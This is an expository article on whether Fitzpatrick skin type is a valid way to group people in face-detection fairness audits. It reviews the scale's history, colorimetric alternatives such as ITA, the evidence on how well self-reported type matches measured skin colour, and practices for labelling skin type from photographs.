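# Fitzpatrick Skin Type in Face-Detection Audits: Validity Problems and Their Effect on Measured Disparities

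## The Fitzpatrick scale and the face-detection audit

A face-detection audit tests whether software that finds faces in images misses some groups of people more often than others. The auditor runs the software on a set of photographs, sorts the people in them into groups, and compares the groups' error rates. The attribute used to sort people, called the stratification variable, may be age, sex or race. In many audits it is Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale (I to VI) that the dermatologist Thomas B. Fitzpatrick devised in the 1970s to record how a person's skin reacts to the sun.

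"Fitzpatrick type" now refers to two things. In the strict sense, it is a skin type determined by asking a person how their skin burns and tans. Most face-detection audits instead use a photo-assigned Fitzpatrick label, which is a number from I to VI that an annotator or a program gives to a face in an image without asking the person.

### A scale for setting ultraviolet doses

In 1975 Fitzpatrick needed a way to choose the first dose of ultraviolet light for people with psoriasis. The treatment, photochemotherapy, combines long-wave ultraviolet (UVA) light with methoxsalen, a drug patients swallow to make their skin more sensitive to light, and too high a dose of UVA causes burns. Clinicians had been judging tolerance by hair and eye colour, and Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019), in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*, report that fair-skinned patients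 suffered toxic reactions to doses chosen this way. Fitzpatrick therefore added patients' reports of how their skin reacted to sun. The scale seems to have worked well for its original purpose. In multi-centre psoriasis studies that used it to set doses, only 2 to 3% of patients failed to improve or had to stop treatment.

To answer the questions, patients recall their first unprotected sun exposure of the summer and report whether their skin had burned a day later and whether it had tanned after a week. *Colorimetric Scale for Skin of Color* (Cohen, DiMarco and colleagues, 2023) gives the exposure as 45 to 60 minutes, or three "minimal erythema doses". One dose is roughly enough to redden the skin, and Fitzpatrick equated it with 15 to 30 minutes of noon sun at a northern latitude between 20 and 45 degrees. Type I skin burns and does not tan, type IV rarely burns and tans easily, and types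 II and III fall between them. The 1975 scale ended at type IV because it described only white skin.

*Fitzpatrick skin typing* (Sachdeva, 2009) gives a different origin for the scale, tracing types I to III to a 1972 sunscreen study of fair-skinned Australians in Brisbane. This is hard to reconcile with the account most medical authors repeat, in which a four-type scale was created for psoriasis patients in 1975. In both accounts, the scale was based on sunburn and tanning in fair-skinned people.

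The table below shows the six Fitzpatrick types, as Cohen and colleagues list them, next to the answer choices that Sommers and colleagues gave women in Philadelphia and San Juan.

| Type | Unexposed skin | Burning | Tanning | Answer offered by Sommers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | White | Always | Never | Very fair, always burns, never tans |
| II | White | Usually | Below average, with difficulty | Fair, burns easily |
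| III | White | Sometimes, mildly | About average | Fair, sometimes burns |
| IV | White | Rarely | Above average, with ease | Beige-olive, burns minimally |
| V | Brown | Very rarely or never | Very easily | Moderate brown, rarely burns |
| VI | Black | Never | Always | Dark brown or black, never burns |

Every answer in the last column names both a skin colour and a reaction to the sun, so a woman with moderately brown skin who burns easily has to choose between the answer that matches her colour and the one that matches her reaction. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) also used a single question with six answers, but these mention only sensitivity, burning and tanning until type VI, which includes "deeply pigmented". The Australian radiation-protection agency ARPANSA (2022) has a longer questionnaire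 that scores each answer from 0 to 4. Some items ask how badly the skin burns and how brown it gets. Others ask how often the person tans and when they last exposed their skin to the sun or a tanning bed, which scores 0 for more than three months ago and 4 for the last day. In the scored form that Sachdeva describes, the total score determines the type, so a fortnight at the beach can raise the total although the skin's underlying sensitivity has not changed. If an audit reports "self-reported Fitzpatrick type" without printing the questions, readers cannot tell which version it used.

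### How types V and VI came in

Sources disagree on when the scale acquired its last two types. Sommers and colleagues say 1986. Howard and colleagues say 1988, the year of Fitzpatrick's article *The validity and practicality of sun-reactive skin types I through VI*, which later authors usually cite for the six-type version. But Cohen and colleagues, who based their table on the same article, say that brown-skinned and black-skinned people were added in 1976. The 1976 date is better supported, and 1988 is best taken as the year of the standard description.

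For an audit, how types V and VI were added matters more than when. Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd (2018), in *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, write that type V was added for brown skin of Asian and Latin American origin and type VI for dark skin of African origin. They describe types I to IV as based on the skin's response to ultraviolet light, and V and VI as based on pigmentation or ethnic origin. Cohen and colleagues similarly write that the clinician first looks at whether the patient is white, brown or black, and uses burning and tanning to determine the type only for white patients. The table also has burning and tanning entries for types V and VI, but on this account they describe what clinicians expect of brown and black skin and are not used to assign patients to those types.

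So the scale changes its basis partway up, since the step from II to III means less burning, while the step from IV to V largely means a different skin colour or ancestry. An analyst who averages the types, or who fits a line and reports the effect of "one additional type", treats these steps as equal when they differ in kind. The scale also gives four classes to white skin and two to everybody else. A scale built like this is unlikely to follow skin colour closely among darker-skinned people, and Sommers and colleagues found that it follows skin colour weakly within racial groups.

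Dermatologists nevertheless came to use the types to describe skin colour, well before computer scientists took an interest. Howard and colleagues note that patients at first reported their own type, and that doctors later began to estimate it by inspection. In *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, a review from the US Food and Drug Administration, Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024) add that the scale became a tool for describing skin colour and ethnicity, although no established palette defines the colour of each type. *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color*, a commentary in The Hospitalist, recommends reserving the scale for its original purpose of estimating the response to ultraviolet light.

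### Sun reaction, skin tone and skin colour

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for several properties. Sun reaction is how skin burns and tans. Skin tone is how light or dark a person's skin is. Measured skin colour is the reading from a colorimeter, a calibrated instrument held against the skin. Apparent skin colour is the colour of the skin in one image, which also depends on the lighting, the camera and the processing.

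Even instrument readings depend on where on the body they are taken. Vasudevan and colleagues distinguish constitutive pigmentation, which a person has without any sun exposure, from facultative pigmentation, which includes tanning. Sommers and colleagues measured the inner upper arm, which gets little sun, so their readings came close to the constitutive colour. Howard and colleagues measured the cheekbone with a colorimeter and did not clean the skin first, so their readings include tan and makeup. The arm is the better site for dermatology, but the cheek is probably better for studying cameras, because it is the skin the camera records.

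Instruments usually report colour in the CIE L\*a\*b\* space, an international standard from 1976 that approximates human vision with three axes. L\* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The a\* axis runs from green to red and the b\* axis from blue to yellow. Skin generally falls between about 20 and 85 on L\*. The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines lightness and yellowness into one score:

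ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180 / π

The ITA is measured in degrees, and a higher angle means lighter skin. Skin with L\* of 70 and b\* of 15 has an ITA of about 53°, and skin with L\* of 42 and b\* of 20 has an ITA of about −22°. Researchers commonly divide the angle into six classes: very light above 55°, light down to 41°, intermediate down to 28°, tan down to 10°, brown down to −30°, and dark below that. (Del Bino and colleagues print the last boundary as 30°, without the minus sign that the order of the classes requires.) The ITA classes have a history similar to that of Fitzpatrick's scale. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, the early work had four classes and stopped at 10°, and later researchers added brown and dark. The newer classes are also much wider, with 40 degrees for brown against 13 for intermediate. Because the angle is continuous, an auditor can use it without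 the classes.

A face detector receives only pixels, so any direct effect of skin colour on its errors must pass through apparent skin colour. Sun reaction is linked to apparent colour only indirectly. It depends partly on pigment, pigment largely determines skin tone, and skin tone is only one of the things that determine how light a face looks in a photograph. Sorting faces by apparent colour would help an engineer explain why the software fails. But if a camera underexposes dark-skinned people and the detector then misses them, those people have still been missed, so a fairness audit needs a variable that describes the person rather than the exposure. Skin tone is such a variable. Fitzpatrick type also describes the person, but it records sun reaction rather than skin tone.

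### How an audit scores a face detector

A face detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. Face recognition is the separate task of deciding whether two images show the same person, and it can fail by matching two strangers or by failing to match two images of one person. Gender classification attaches a label such as "female" to a face. Both usually begin with detection, so they never process a face that the detector misses. Error rates do not carry over from one task to another, because a system can detect every face in an image and still assign the wrong gender to many of them.

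Annotators first draw a true box around every face in the test images. The auditor then scores the detector by comparing each predicted box with the true ones using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The face counts as found at the common threshold of 0.5 but as missed at 0.75, even though a person looking at the image would say the software had found it.

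Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses, so the two sum to 100%. Take an invented test set of 1,000 faces in three groups:

| Group | Faces | Missed | Miss rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 400 | 16 | 4% | 96% |
| Medium | 400 | 20 | 5% | 95% |
| Dark | 200 | 18 | 9% | 91% |

The detector missed 4% of light faces and 9% of dark ones, a gap of 5 percentage points that the overall miss rate of 5.4% does not show. An auditor could report the same counts as recall of 96% for light faces and 91% for dark ones, or could write that the detector missed dark faces more than twice as often, which sounds much worse.

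With more than two groups, some auditors report the standard deviation of the groups' rates. Here the three miss rates average 6%, and their standard deviation is about 2.2 points (dividing by the number of groups). This single number doesn't show which groups have higher miss rates, because swapping the rates of the light and dark groups would leave it unchanged. It also gives the 200 dark faces as much weight as the 400 light ones.

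Average precision is the usual summary metric in object detection. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that really contain a face. Lowering the confidence score at which a box counts usually finds more faces but also lets in more false boxes, so recall rises while precision tends to fall. Average precision summarises that trade-off over all cut-offs as the area under the curve of precision against recall, where 1 is perfect. It works well for ranking detectors but is awkward for comparing groups of people, because a false box around an object such as a lamp has no skin tone. An auditor who wants average precision by group therefore needs a rule for assigning false boxes to groups. Miss rates don't need this rule because every missed face belongs to a person.

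A face-detection audit needs a test set that includes faces that are difficult to detect. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) point out in *Gender Shades* that most large face datasets were built using a face detector. The MegaFace team, for example, used a detector called Head Hunter to select a million images from a collection of Flickr photographs. Faces that the detector could not find never entered the dataset. If other detectors tend to fail on the same faces, an audit using such data will understate the miss rate, especially for the group whose faces the first detector missed most often. To avoid this problem, the team behind IJB-A, a US government benchmark, selected its images without a detector.

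### From the clinic to computer vision

*Gender Shades* also brought the Fitzpatrick scale into the field. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted to compare the accuracy of commercial gender classifiers across groups. They avoided grouping people by race because appearance varies widely within a racial category, and the categories differ between countries and change over time. Skin type seemed to them more visually precise. It was also relevant to a suspected cause of failure, since default camera settings favour lighter skin. They chose Fitzpatrick's scale because it had scientific origins and was respected by dermatologists, but acknowledged that it is skewed towards lighter skin and divides the skin tones of the rest of the world only coarsely.

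"Gender Shades" introduced a test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, with official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators, including the paper's two authors, labelled the portraits, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist gave the final skin-type labels. They did not ask the parliamentarians about sunburn. The study grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker". Across three commercial gender classifiers, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

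Those figures measure errors in gender classification, not how often a detector misses a face. They also depend less on fine distinctions in the Fitzpatrick scale than its prominence in the paper suggests. Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately picked countries at opposite ends of the range, and by their own breakdown about 570 of the 589 darker subjects sat in African parliaments. An annotator could confuse II with III, or V with VI, without moving anyone between the lighter and darker groups. In a set of street photographs, with people of every shade in every kind of light, confusing adjacent types is more likely to put someone in the wrong group.

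The scale quickly spread beyond the study of faces. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that developers publish with a trained model to report how it performs under different conditions and for different groups. They suggested Fitzpatrick skin type as one way to define the groups, which gave the scale a place in machine-learning documentation generally. In the same year Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern used it to test object detectors. They had annotators sort pedestrians in driving footage into types I to III and IV to VI, and reported that the detectors performed worse on the second group. Their study is closer to a face-detection audit than *Gender Shades* is, because it scored the boxes that detectors drew, but those boxes enclosed whole bodies, often small and far from the camera.

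Howard and colleagues, who work on biometric testing in the United States, object to the labels in both studies. Raters judged existing images, nobody interviewed the people shown, and neither team checked its labels against types obtained by interview. They conclude that the raters' labels were "almost certainly not" Fitzpatrick types as medicine understands the term. They argue that changing the questions or categories of an ordinal scale creates a new scale, which needs its own validation, so their objection would hold even if every rater had agreed. They point to the skin-tone descriptions that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, attached to one of its face benchmarks. Those descriptions also have six steps but are not called Fitzpatrick types.

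## How well self-reported Fitzpatrick type matches measured skin colour

An auditor could avoid photo-assigned labels by finding the people in the test set and asking them how their skin burns and tans. The answers would give true Fitzpatrick types, but they would sort people by skin colour only if type and colour are correlated. Several research teams have checked this by asking people for their type and then measuring their skin colour with an instrument.

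### The Maryland test

Howard and colleagues ran the test most relevant to face audits at the Maryland Test Facility, a biometrics laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security. The 345 volunteers were members of the public taking part in a May 2019 trial of face cameras; 181 identified as Black or African-American and 164 as White. Staff took a colorimeter reading from each cheekbone and averaged the two L\* values. Volunteers reported their Fitzpatrick type by answering one six-option question on a paper survey. Black volunteers most often chose type VI, and White volunteers most often chose type III.

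The team compared type with lightness using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on whether the person with the higher type in each pair also has the darker skin. A tau of 1 means that this is true of every pair, and 0 means that as many pairs contradict the pattern as fit it. Across all 345 people, tau was 0.51 for type and 0.68 for race, which was recorded as just two categories. Within each racial group, tau for type fell to 0.23. If there were no ties, the person with the higher type would have the darker skin in about 62 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

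Predicting lightness from the survey answers led to the same conclusion. Fitzpatrick type alone explained 48% of the variance in lightness (the spread of readings between people), race alone explained 72%, and the two together explained 77%. Adding Fitzpatrick type to race therefore explained 5 of the remaining 28 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain.

Self-reported type can correlate strongly with skin colour across a whole sample even if it is uninformative within each group, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people have an average L\* of 60 and another 100 have an average of 44, with a standard deviation of 6 in each group. Each person chooses a type by coin toss, between II and III in the first group and between V and VI in the second. Type then carries no information about skin colour within either group. Across all 200 people, however, the correlation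 between type and lightness is about −0.76, and type explains roughly 58% of the variance, because the answers separate the two groups.

The Maryland data are a milder case of this. A cut-off at an L\* of 52 separates the Black volunteers from the White ones with an error rate of about 10%. It also separates those who chose the same type, with its highest error rate, again about 10%, in type III. If type followed colour closely, Black and White volunteers who chose the same type would have similar skin colour, and the cut-off would not separate them.

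The correlation drops within racial groups partly because skin colour varies less within one group than across two, and any imperfect measure correlates less well when the thing it measures varies less. A bathroom scale that can be off by two kilos either way will usually rank the members of a family correctly by weight, but not a team of lightweight boxers. The drop is therefore not entirely due to flaws in self-reported Fitzpatrick type, but it is still a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a detector misses darker-skinned Black people more often than lighter-skinned ones.

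The study's comparison with race is limited because the sample had only two racial groups. Their lightness readings formed two distinct peaks, so race was bound to predict lightness well. Race would predict it less well in a sample with many Latino or South Asian people. The team also tested only one wording of the question, at one laboratory, and measured colour only on the face.

### A wider sample

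A later study by much the same team removed some of these limits. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,747 volunteers at two locations who identified as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Each volunteer picked a Fitzpatrick description and matched their own skin to two palettes of ten colours. One was the Monk Skin Tone scale, designed for labelling people in images, and the other was the team's own.

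The researchers then did the reverse, predicting each person's answers from their measured skin colour and race. The best models explained 30% of the variance in answers for Fitzpatrick type, 57% for the Monk scale and 61% for the team's own palette. The palette models had a slight advantage because they also included the test location and the background colour on the screen. But the same people gave all three answers, so a narrow range of skin colours cannot explain the much lower figure for Fitzpatrick type.

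The steps between Fitzpatrick types were also too large. With race held constant, each one-type increase corresponded to a drop of 14.7 units in L\*. The volunteers' L\* values ran from about 30 to 70, so at that rate the whole sample covered fewer than three of the six types.

### What the medical studies found

Dermatologists and public-health researchers had been making similar comparisons for years, usually because they wanted to identify people at risk of skin cancer. Sommers and colleagues had interviewers read the six descriptions to 446 women and measured the inner upper arm with a spectrophotometer. The average L\* fell at every step, from 68.0 for type I to 42.8 for type VI, and the overall correlation of −0.77 means that lightness and type shared about 60% of their variance. Within groups the correlation was −0.48 for White women, −0.52 for women with other identities and −0.23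 for Black women, for whom the shared variance was only 5%. (The White and Black groups both included Hispanic women.)

The figure for Black women is low because 128 of the 180 (71%) chose type VI, so the scale captures little of the variation among them. In the middle of the scale, the types overlap. Women who chose type IV averaged 57.3 with a standard deviation of 10.1, and the averages for types II, III and V all fall within one standard deviation of that.

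The largest study to measure skin colour with an instrument is older and found even weaker correlations. Galindo, Mayer and colleagues (2007), in *Sun Sensitivity in 5 US Ethnoracial Groups*, surveyed letter carriers at 70 postal stations in Southern California. For 2,413 of them, they had both a skin type, on the four-type version of the scale, and a facial lightness (L\*) reading. They asked an unusually precise question about how the carriers' skin reacts to its first half-hour of midday summer sun without sunscreen. The correlations between type and L\* ranged from −0.29 among Pacific Islanders to −0.01 among Asians. Among white carriers, the average L\* differed by less than 3 units between type I and type IV.

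Galindo and colleagues nevertheless call self-reported type valid for every group except Asians, because the other correlations differed significantly from zero. That standard is too lenient, since with 1,284 white carriers a correlation of −0.22 is easily significant although it accounts for less than 5% of the variance. The instrument does not explain the weak correlations, because two people measuring the same face got almost identical rankings. The team suggest that measuring sun-exposed skin may have weakened the associations. They had planned to measure the inner arm too, but found that it was also getting sun. The exposed face is still the right site to measure for a face audit.

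Chan, Ehrlich and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the role of race in quantitative measures of skin pigmentation*, evaluated 558 people and took instrument readings from the inner arms of a subset. Race correlated poorly with the readings, at less than 0.40 for spectrometry and more weakly than −0.31 for colorimetry, whereas in Maryland race was the best predictor of colour. The two results are compatible because only 76 of the 558 people were nonwhite, and race can't explain much of the variation in colour when nearly everyone belongs to one group. An auditor can't use either result to judge how well race would predict colour in a different population. Galindo and colleagues report from the same study that, within groups, Fitzpatrick type correlated with measured melanin at 0.28 for white participants, 0.29 for Hispanic participants and 0.42 for Black participants, although only the correlation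 for white participants was statistically significant.

The best evidence for the scale comes from *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, in which Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people in Canada with two devices. Self-reported type correlated with ITA at −0.88 for one device and −0.82 for the other, much stronger than in the studies of letter carriers or Black women. Recruitment explains much of the difference. The team used people's own estimates of their type to balance the sample, then invited more people with light or dark skin. Including many people at the extremes raises the correlation, as the coin-tossing example shows. The paper gives no figures within racial groups.

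Instrument measurements are also imperfect. The two devices in their study ranked people similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, but one gave ITA values that averaged 36 degrees lower. One participant who reported type I, the lightest, had a reading of −32°, which is in the dark class.

The table gives the absolute value of each correlation. The Maryland figures are Kendall's tau, which is usually lower than the ordinary correlations used in the other rows.

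| Source | People and site | Whole sample | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | 345, cheekbone | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Sommers and colleagues | 446 women, inner upper arm | 0.77 | Black 0.23, White 0.48, other 0.52 |
| Galindo and colleagues | 2,413, face | Not given | Asian 0.01, Black 0.15, white 0.22, Hispanic 0.25, Pacific Islander 0.29 |
| Chan and colleagues | Subset of 558, inner upper arm | Not given | White 0.28, Hispanic 0.29, Black 0.42 |
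| Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues | 52, forehead | 0.82 and 0.88 | Not given |

*Reply*, by researchers who had tested wearable heart-rate sensors, disputes critics' claim that a weak correlation between Fitzpatrick type and skin colour was well established. Of the three references the critics gave, two did not assess the scale, and tracing their sources led to a single study of 43 Thai volunteers. The complaint about the citations is fair, but the larger studies in the table supply the evidence those references lacked. *Reply* also cites studies in which visual ratings of skin tone agreed with spectrophotometer readings, but those ratings were made by looking at skin, not by asking people how they sunburn.

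### Comparisons that look like tests of the scale

*Fitzpatrick skin type, Individual Typology Angle and melanin index*, by Wilkes, Wright and colleagues, reports measurements from the inner upper arms of 556 people in Pretoria in October 2014. Of the participants, 390 were Black, 99 White, 51 Indian or Asian and 16 Coloured, a South African term for people of mixed ancestry. One device measured Individual Typology Angle (ITA) and another measured melanin index, and the two readings correlated at −0.98. This is one of some studies that seem to validate the Fitzpatrick scale against an instrument but don't, since the correlation is between two instrument readings and doesn't involve self-reported type.

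The paper also reports a correlation of 0.95 between ITA classes and "Fitzpatrick skin type". The researchers assigned those types from the melanin readings, using cut-offs they chose themselves (above 750 for type VI, for instance), and did not use what participants said about burning and tanning. The correlation therefore shows that two pigment meters agree when their readings are divided into six bins. It does not show that self-reported type matches skin colour.

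Individual Typology Angle (ITA) classes are easily substituted for Fitzpatrick types because both scales have six categories. *Individual Typology Angle and Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes are Not Equivalent in Photodermatology*, a 2022 letter, reports that recent studies had treated the two as synonymous. In the letter's own data they correlated poorly, so an auditor who computes ITA should report it as ITA.

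In *Self-reported pigmentary phenotypes and race are significant but incomplete predictors*, He, McCulloch and colleagues (2014) asked whether a person's appearance predicts their Fitzpatrick type. They collected 3,386 survey responses through social media and community events, and sought out ethnic minorities. Respondents reported how their skin reacts to half an hour outside without sunscreen, gave their race, hair colour and eye colour, and matched the inside of their wrist to a colour chart.

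Every racial group included all six types. About 39% of white respondents chose types IV to VI, and 11% of Black respondents chose types I to III. Among respondents with the lightest colouring, 204 chose type V or VI, so an audit that sorted them by Fitzpatrick type would count them as dark-skinned. Even the full statistical model, which included race, missed a person's type by 0.92 of a step on average. The abstract reports this as "92% accuracy" to within one type, a different claim that the results do not support. The study did not measure skin colour with an instrument, and more than three-quarters of respondents picked one of the two lightest colours on the chart, so it is weaker evidence about colour than its size suggests. It is still good evidence that observers cannot reliably predict a person's answer to the Fitzpatrick question from their appearance.

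### Does it predict sunburn?

The Fitzpatrick scale is meant to predict how skin reacts to the sun, and it could do that well even if it matched skin colour poorly. Sommers and colleagues also asked the women whether they had had a red, blistering or painful sunburn in the past year. Based on the counts in the paper, 43% of women with type I had had one, compared with 31% for type II, 19% for III, 20% for IV, 11% for V and 2% for VI. Those counts add up to 71 women with a sunburn, but the paper gives 107 elsewhere, so the order of the types is safer to rely on than the percentages.

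The order is what Fitzpatrick would have predicted, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A woman who remembers last summer's sunburn will naturally choose "burns easily", so her two answers agree because they come from the same memory. Race also affects the comparison, since 36% of White women but only 5% of Black women reported a sunburn.

A laboratory test avoids relying on memory by shining ultraviolet light on the skin and finding the smallest dose that reddens it. Sommers and colleagues cite two studies comparing this dose with skin type, with conflicting results. In 22 people of types II to IV, the dose rose steadily with type, but among 790 White students the two were not significantly correlated. They also cite a national US sample of 2,656 people in which type correlated with sun sensitivity at 0.35 for non-Hispanic white participants, 0.27 for Mexican Hispanic participants and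 0.09 for Black participants. A paper by He and colleagues cites their earlier finding that, among American organ-transplant recipients, the risk of squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, rose with each step down the scale.

Fitzpatrick type indicates sun risk mostly for white people, and its description is often wrong for Black people. In Pretoria, 53% of the Black participants told Wilkes and colleagues that their skin burned on first exposure, with or without tanning afterwards, while the standard description of type VI is "never burns". Wilkes and colleagues argue that most Black people should not be classed as type VI, since 96% said the sun affected their skin in some way. That figure includes the 43% whose skin only tanned, which the usual description of type VI allows, so the 53% who burned are better evidence for the argument. Goon, Banfield and colleagues (2021), in *Skin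 cancers in skin types IV–VI*, call the "never or rarely burns" categories "wholly inaccurate" and warn that they give patients and doctors a false sense of security.

### Why the answers stray from skin colour

People can judge their own skin colour reasonably well. In *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter*, Martin, Zaman and colleagues (2023) had 188 people in Arizona choose from nine printed shades, and the choices correlated at 0.81 with the melanin reading from the inner arm. Half the sample was White and only 4% was African American, so this result holds mainly for light and medium skin. The mismatch between self-reported Fitzpatrick type and measured colour is therefore largely due to what the Fitzpatrick question asks.

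People report their Fitzpatrick type by answering questions about burning and tanning, which are worded to suit pale skin. Redness, the usual sign of a burn, is harder to see on dark skin. In a study of 270 people that Sommers and colleagues summarise, 114 gave answers that fitted none of the six types, and some Black participants said their skin did not tan but did get darker. In another study, 59% of 2,085 Black Californians chose "none of the above describes me". An audit would have to drop these people or assign them a type they had rejected.

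Better wording may make self-reported type match measured skin colour much more closely. Sommers and colleagues report that type correlated with melanin at 0.88 when researchers gave 350 Mexican American and Puerto Rican adults a version of the question adapted for people of colour. This is the highest correlation for any one ethnic group in this literature, and it should be replicated in other populations. Sommers and colleagues are cautious about the adapted classification because nobody had tested its validity and its wording did not seem to come from interviews with patients.

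People who always wear sunscreen or stay in the shade may also not know how their skin would react to an hour of unprotected summer sun. Martin and colleagues found that people who reported no tan had more melanin in the forearm, on average, than people who reported a deep one. They attribute this to the "no tan" group including both very fair people who cannot tan and naturally dark people who never try. Answers also change when researchers repeat the question. In earlier studies of white people, agreement between first and second answers about skin type ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 on kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

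Race and ethnicity also affect self-reported type. At the same measured skin colour, Cook and colleagues found that Black volunteers placed themselves about a third of a type higher than White volunteers, equivalent to nearly 5 units of L\*. Asian and Hispanic volunteers also placed themselves higher. People may be comparing themselves with those around them. Goon and colleagues note that someone in North Africa or parts of Asia may regard the local population as mainly type III or IV, while a European would call the same people type V. For an audit, this is worse than random error because it separates people of different races on the scale even when their skin colour is the same.

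### Asking someone else

Clinicians often rate the type themselves, but that may not solve these problems. Chan and colleagues found that race correlated at 0.55 with physicians' ratings and at only 0.28 with patients' own answers. The most likely explanation is that physicians judge partly by the patient's apparent race, which would bring back the category that skin type was supposed to replace.

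Agreement between self-reported Fitzpatrick type and another person's rating varies by clinic. *Fitzpatrick Skin Type Self Reporting Versus Provider Reporting* (Bhanot, Bassue and colleagues, 2024) compared patients' and providers' ratings at a single centre. According to Practical Dermatology's *Study Highlights Gaps in Fitzpatrick Skin Type Determination* (2024), the 472 patients and their providers agreed 84% of the time, with more disagreement for men and for patients with darker skin. In the Canadian study, the correlation between experimenters' and participants' ratings was 0.95.

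*A Comparison of Self-reported to Provider Reported Fitzpatrick Skin Type* (Akpunonu, Paulk and colleagues, 2026) compared guardians' and burn physicians' ratings of 96 children at a children's burn clinic in Ohio. Both groups used the same chart of pictures and descriptions. When the guardian chose type II or III, the physician's rating was typically one type lower. When the guardian chose IV, it was typically one higher, and for types I and VI the two usually matched. The abstract also reports that physicians were far more likely to underrate the type of Black children than of white children, with an odds ratio of 77. This is hard to reconcile with the higher ratings for type IV, and the confidence interval runs from 21 to 284, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Guardians rated only 13 of the children as type V or VI.

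None of these three comparisons can show who was right, because each is between two opinions. Akpunonu and colleagues sensibly conclude that anyone who uses the scale should report who assigned the type.

### What remains for an audit

Defenders of the scale can reply that this evidence about colour is irrelevant. Fitzpatrick wanted to know how skin would react to ultraviolet light, and He and colleagues insist that sun sensitivity, race and appearance "are clearly not the same". On this view, a weak correlation with L\* is not a fault in the scale. Kanika Garg and Amy McMichael argue similarly in their June 2026 commentary in Cutis, a dermatology journal, and would add self-identified race and a more detailed assessment of pigmentation where colour matters. They say clinicians still use the scale for colour because it is easy and familiar, and no standard alternative has replaced it.

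The defence is sound, but it is also a reason for auditors to ask about or measure skin tone directly. Sun reaction can affect a detector's errors only through its loose connection with skin tone. Howard and colleagues advise against any use of the scale to evaluate computer vision.

That advice is slightly too strong for types obtained by interview. In a mixed population, people who report type I or II are on average much lighter than people who report type VI, so a large difference in miss rate between those groups would be worth investigating, but it would not show that skin tone was the cause. The type reflects skin colour mainly through differences between racial groups, which may also differ in hairstyle, facial features or the conditions in which they were photographed. To separate these explanations, an analyst has to compare lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people of the same race,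 but the type is least informative about skin colour within a race. Howard and colleagues show in a simulation that if the measure of skin tone is poor enough, a statistical model can attribute to race an effect that skin tone produced.

Auditors also have little practical reason to use Fitzpatrick type instead of measuring skin colour. Using the type properly requires contact with the person, and an auditor who meets people face to face can bring a colorimeter. In the Arizona study, the questionnaire and instrument readings together took about five minutes.

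## Assigning Fitzpatrick labels from photographs

Most auditors never meet the people in their test images, so they rely on labels assigned from photographs. Each label depends on the person's skin, the photograph, and procedural choices that many audits don't report.

### The labelling procedure

Casual Conversations, a video dataset that Facebook released for testing software on different groups of people, used a fairly careful labeling procedure. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) describe 3,011 paid actors who each appear in about 15 one-minute videos. The actors stated their own age and gender, but eight trained raters chose their Fitzpatrick labels from video frames. A label that a rater flagged as uncertain counted as half a vote, and the label with the most votes won. If three raters chose IV with confidence and five chose V with uncertainty,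 the actor would be labeled IV by 3 votes to 2.5.

Each actor has one label, which applies to all their videos regardless of lighting. This suits a fairness audit, where the label should describe the person. Other datasets label each image separately. Those labels match apparent skin colour more closely, but the same person can be labelled type III in one photograph and type V in another.

Auditors also have to decide who labels the photographs. Dermatologists are expensive, so many projects can afford only one. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (Stothers, 2025), for example, used a single dermatologist to label 754 images of diseased skin. With one labeller, a project cannot measure how often a second would have disagreed. Crowd workers are cheaper, so a project can hire many. *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris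 and colleagues, 2022) describes how two companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, labelled Fitzpatrick17k, a public set of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. To qualify at Centaur Labs, a worker had to match the reference labels on 40% of 25 images. Random guessing would score about 17%, and Scale AI's consensus had matched one dermatologist exactly on only 48% of images.

The table compares the procedures used for some well-known image sets. MORPH is a collection of police-style mugshots, and IJB-C is one of the IARPA face benchmarks.

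| Image set | Labellers | Label belongs to | How disagreements were settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | Three annotators and a dermatologist | Person (one portrait each) | The dermatologist decided |
| Casual Conversations | Eight trained raters | Person | Most votes, with uncertain votes counting half |
| IJB-C | Crowd workers | Person | Not specified |
| Fitzpatrick17k, Centaur Labs | Crowd workers, typically 9 to 20 per image | Image | A lead of three votes, or the majority label after 20 |
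| MORPH, first study | Three raters | Image | Majority, or the middle rating if all differed |
| MORPH, second study | Six raters | Image | Rounded average |

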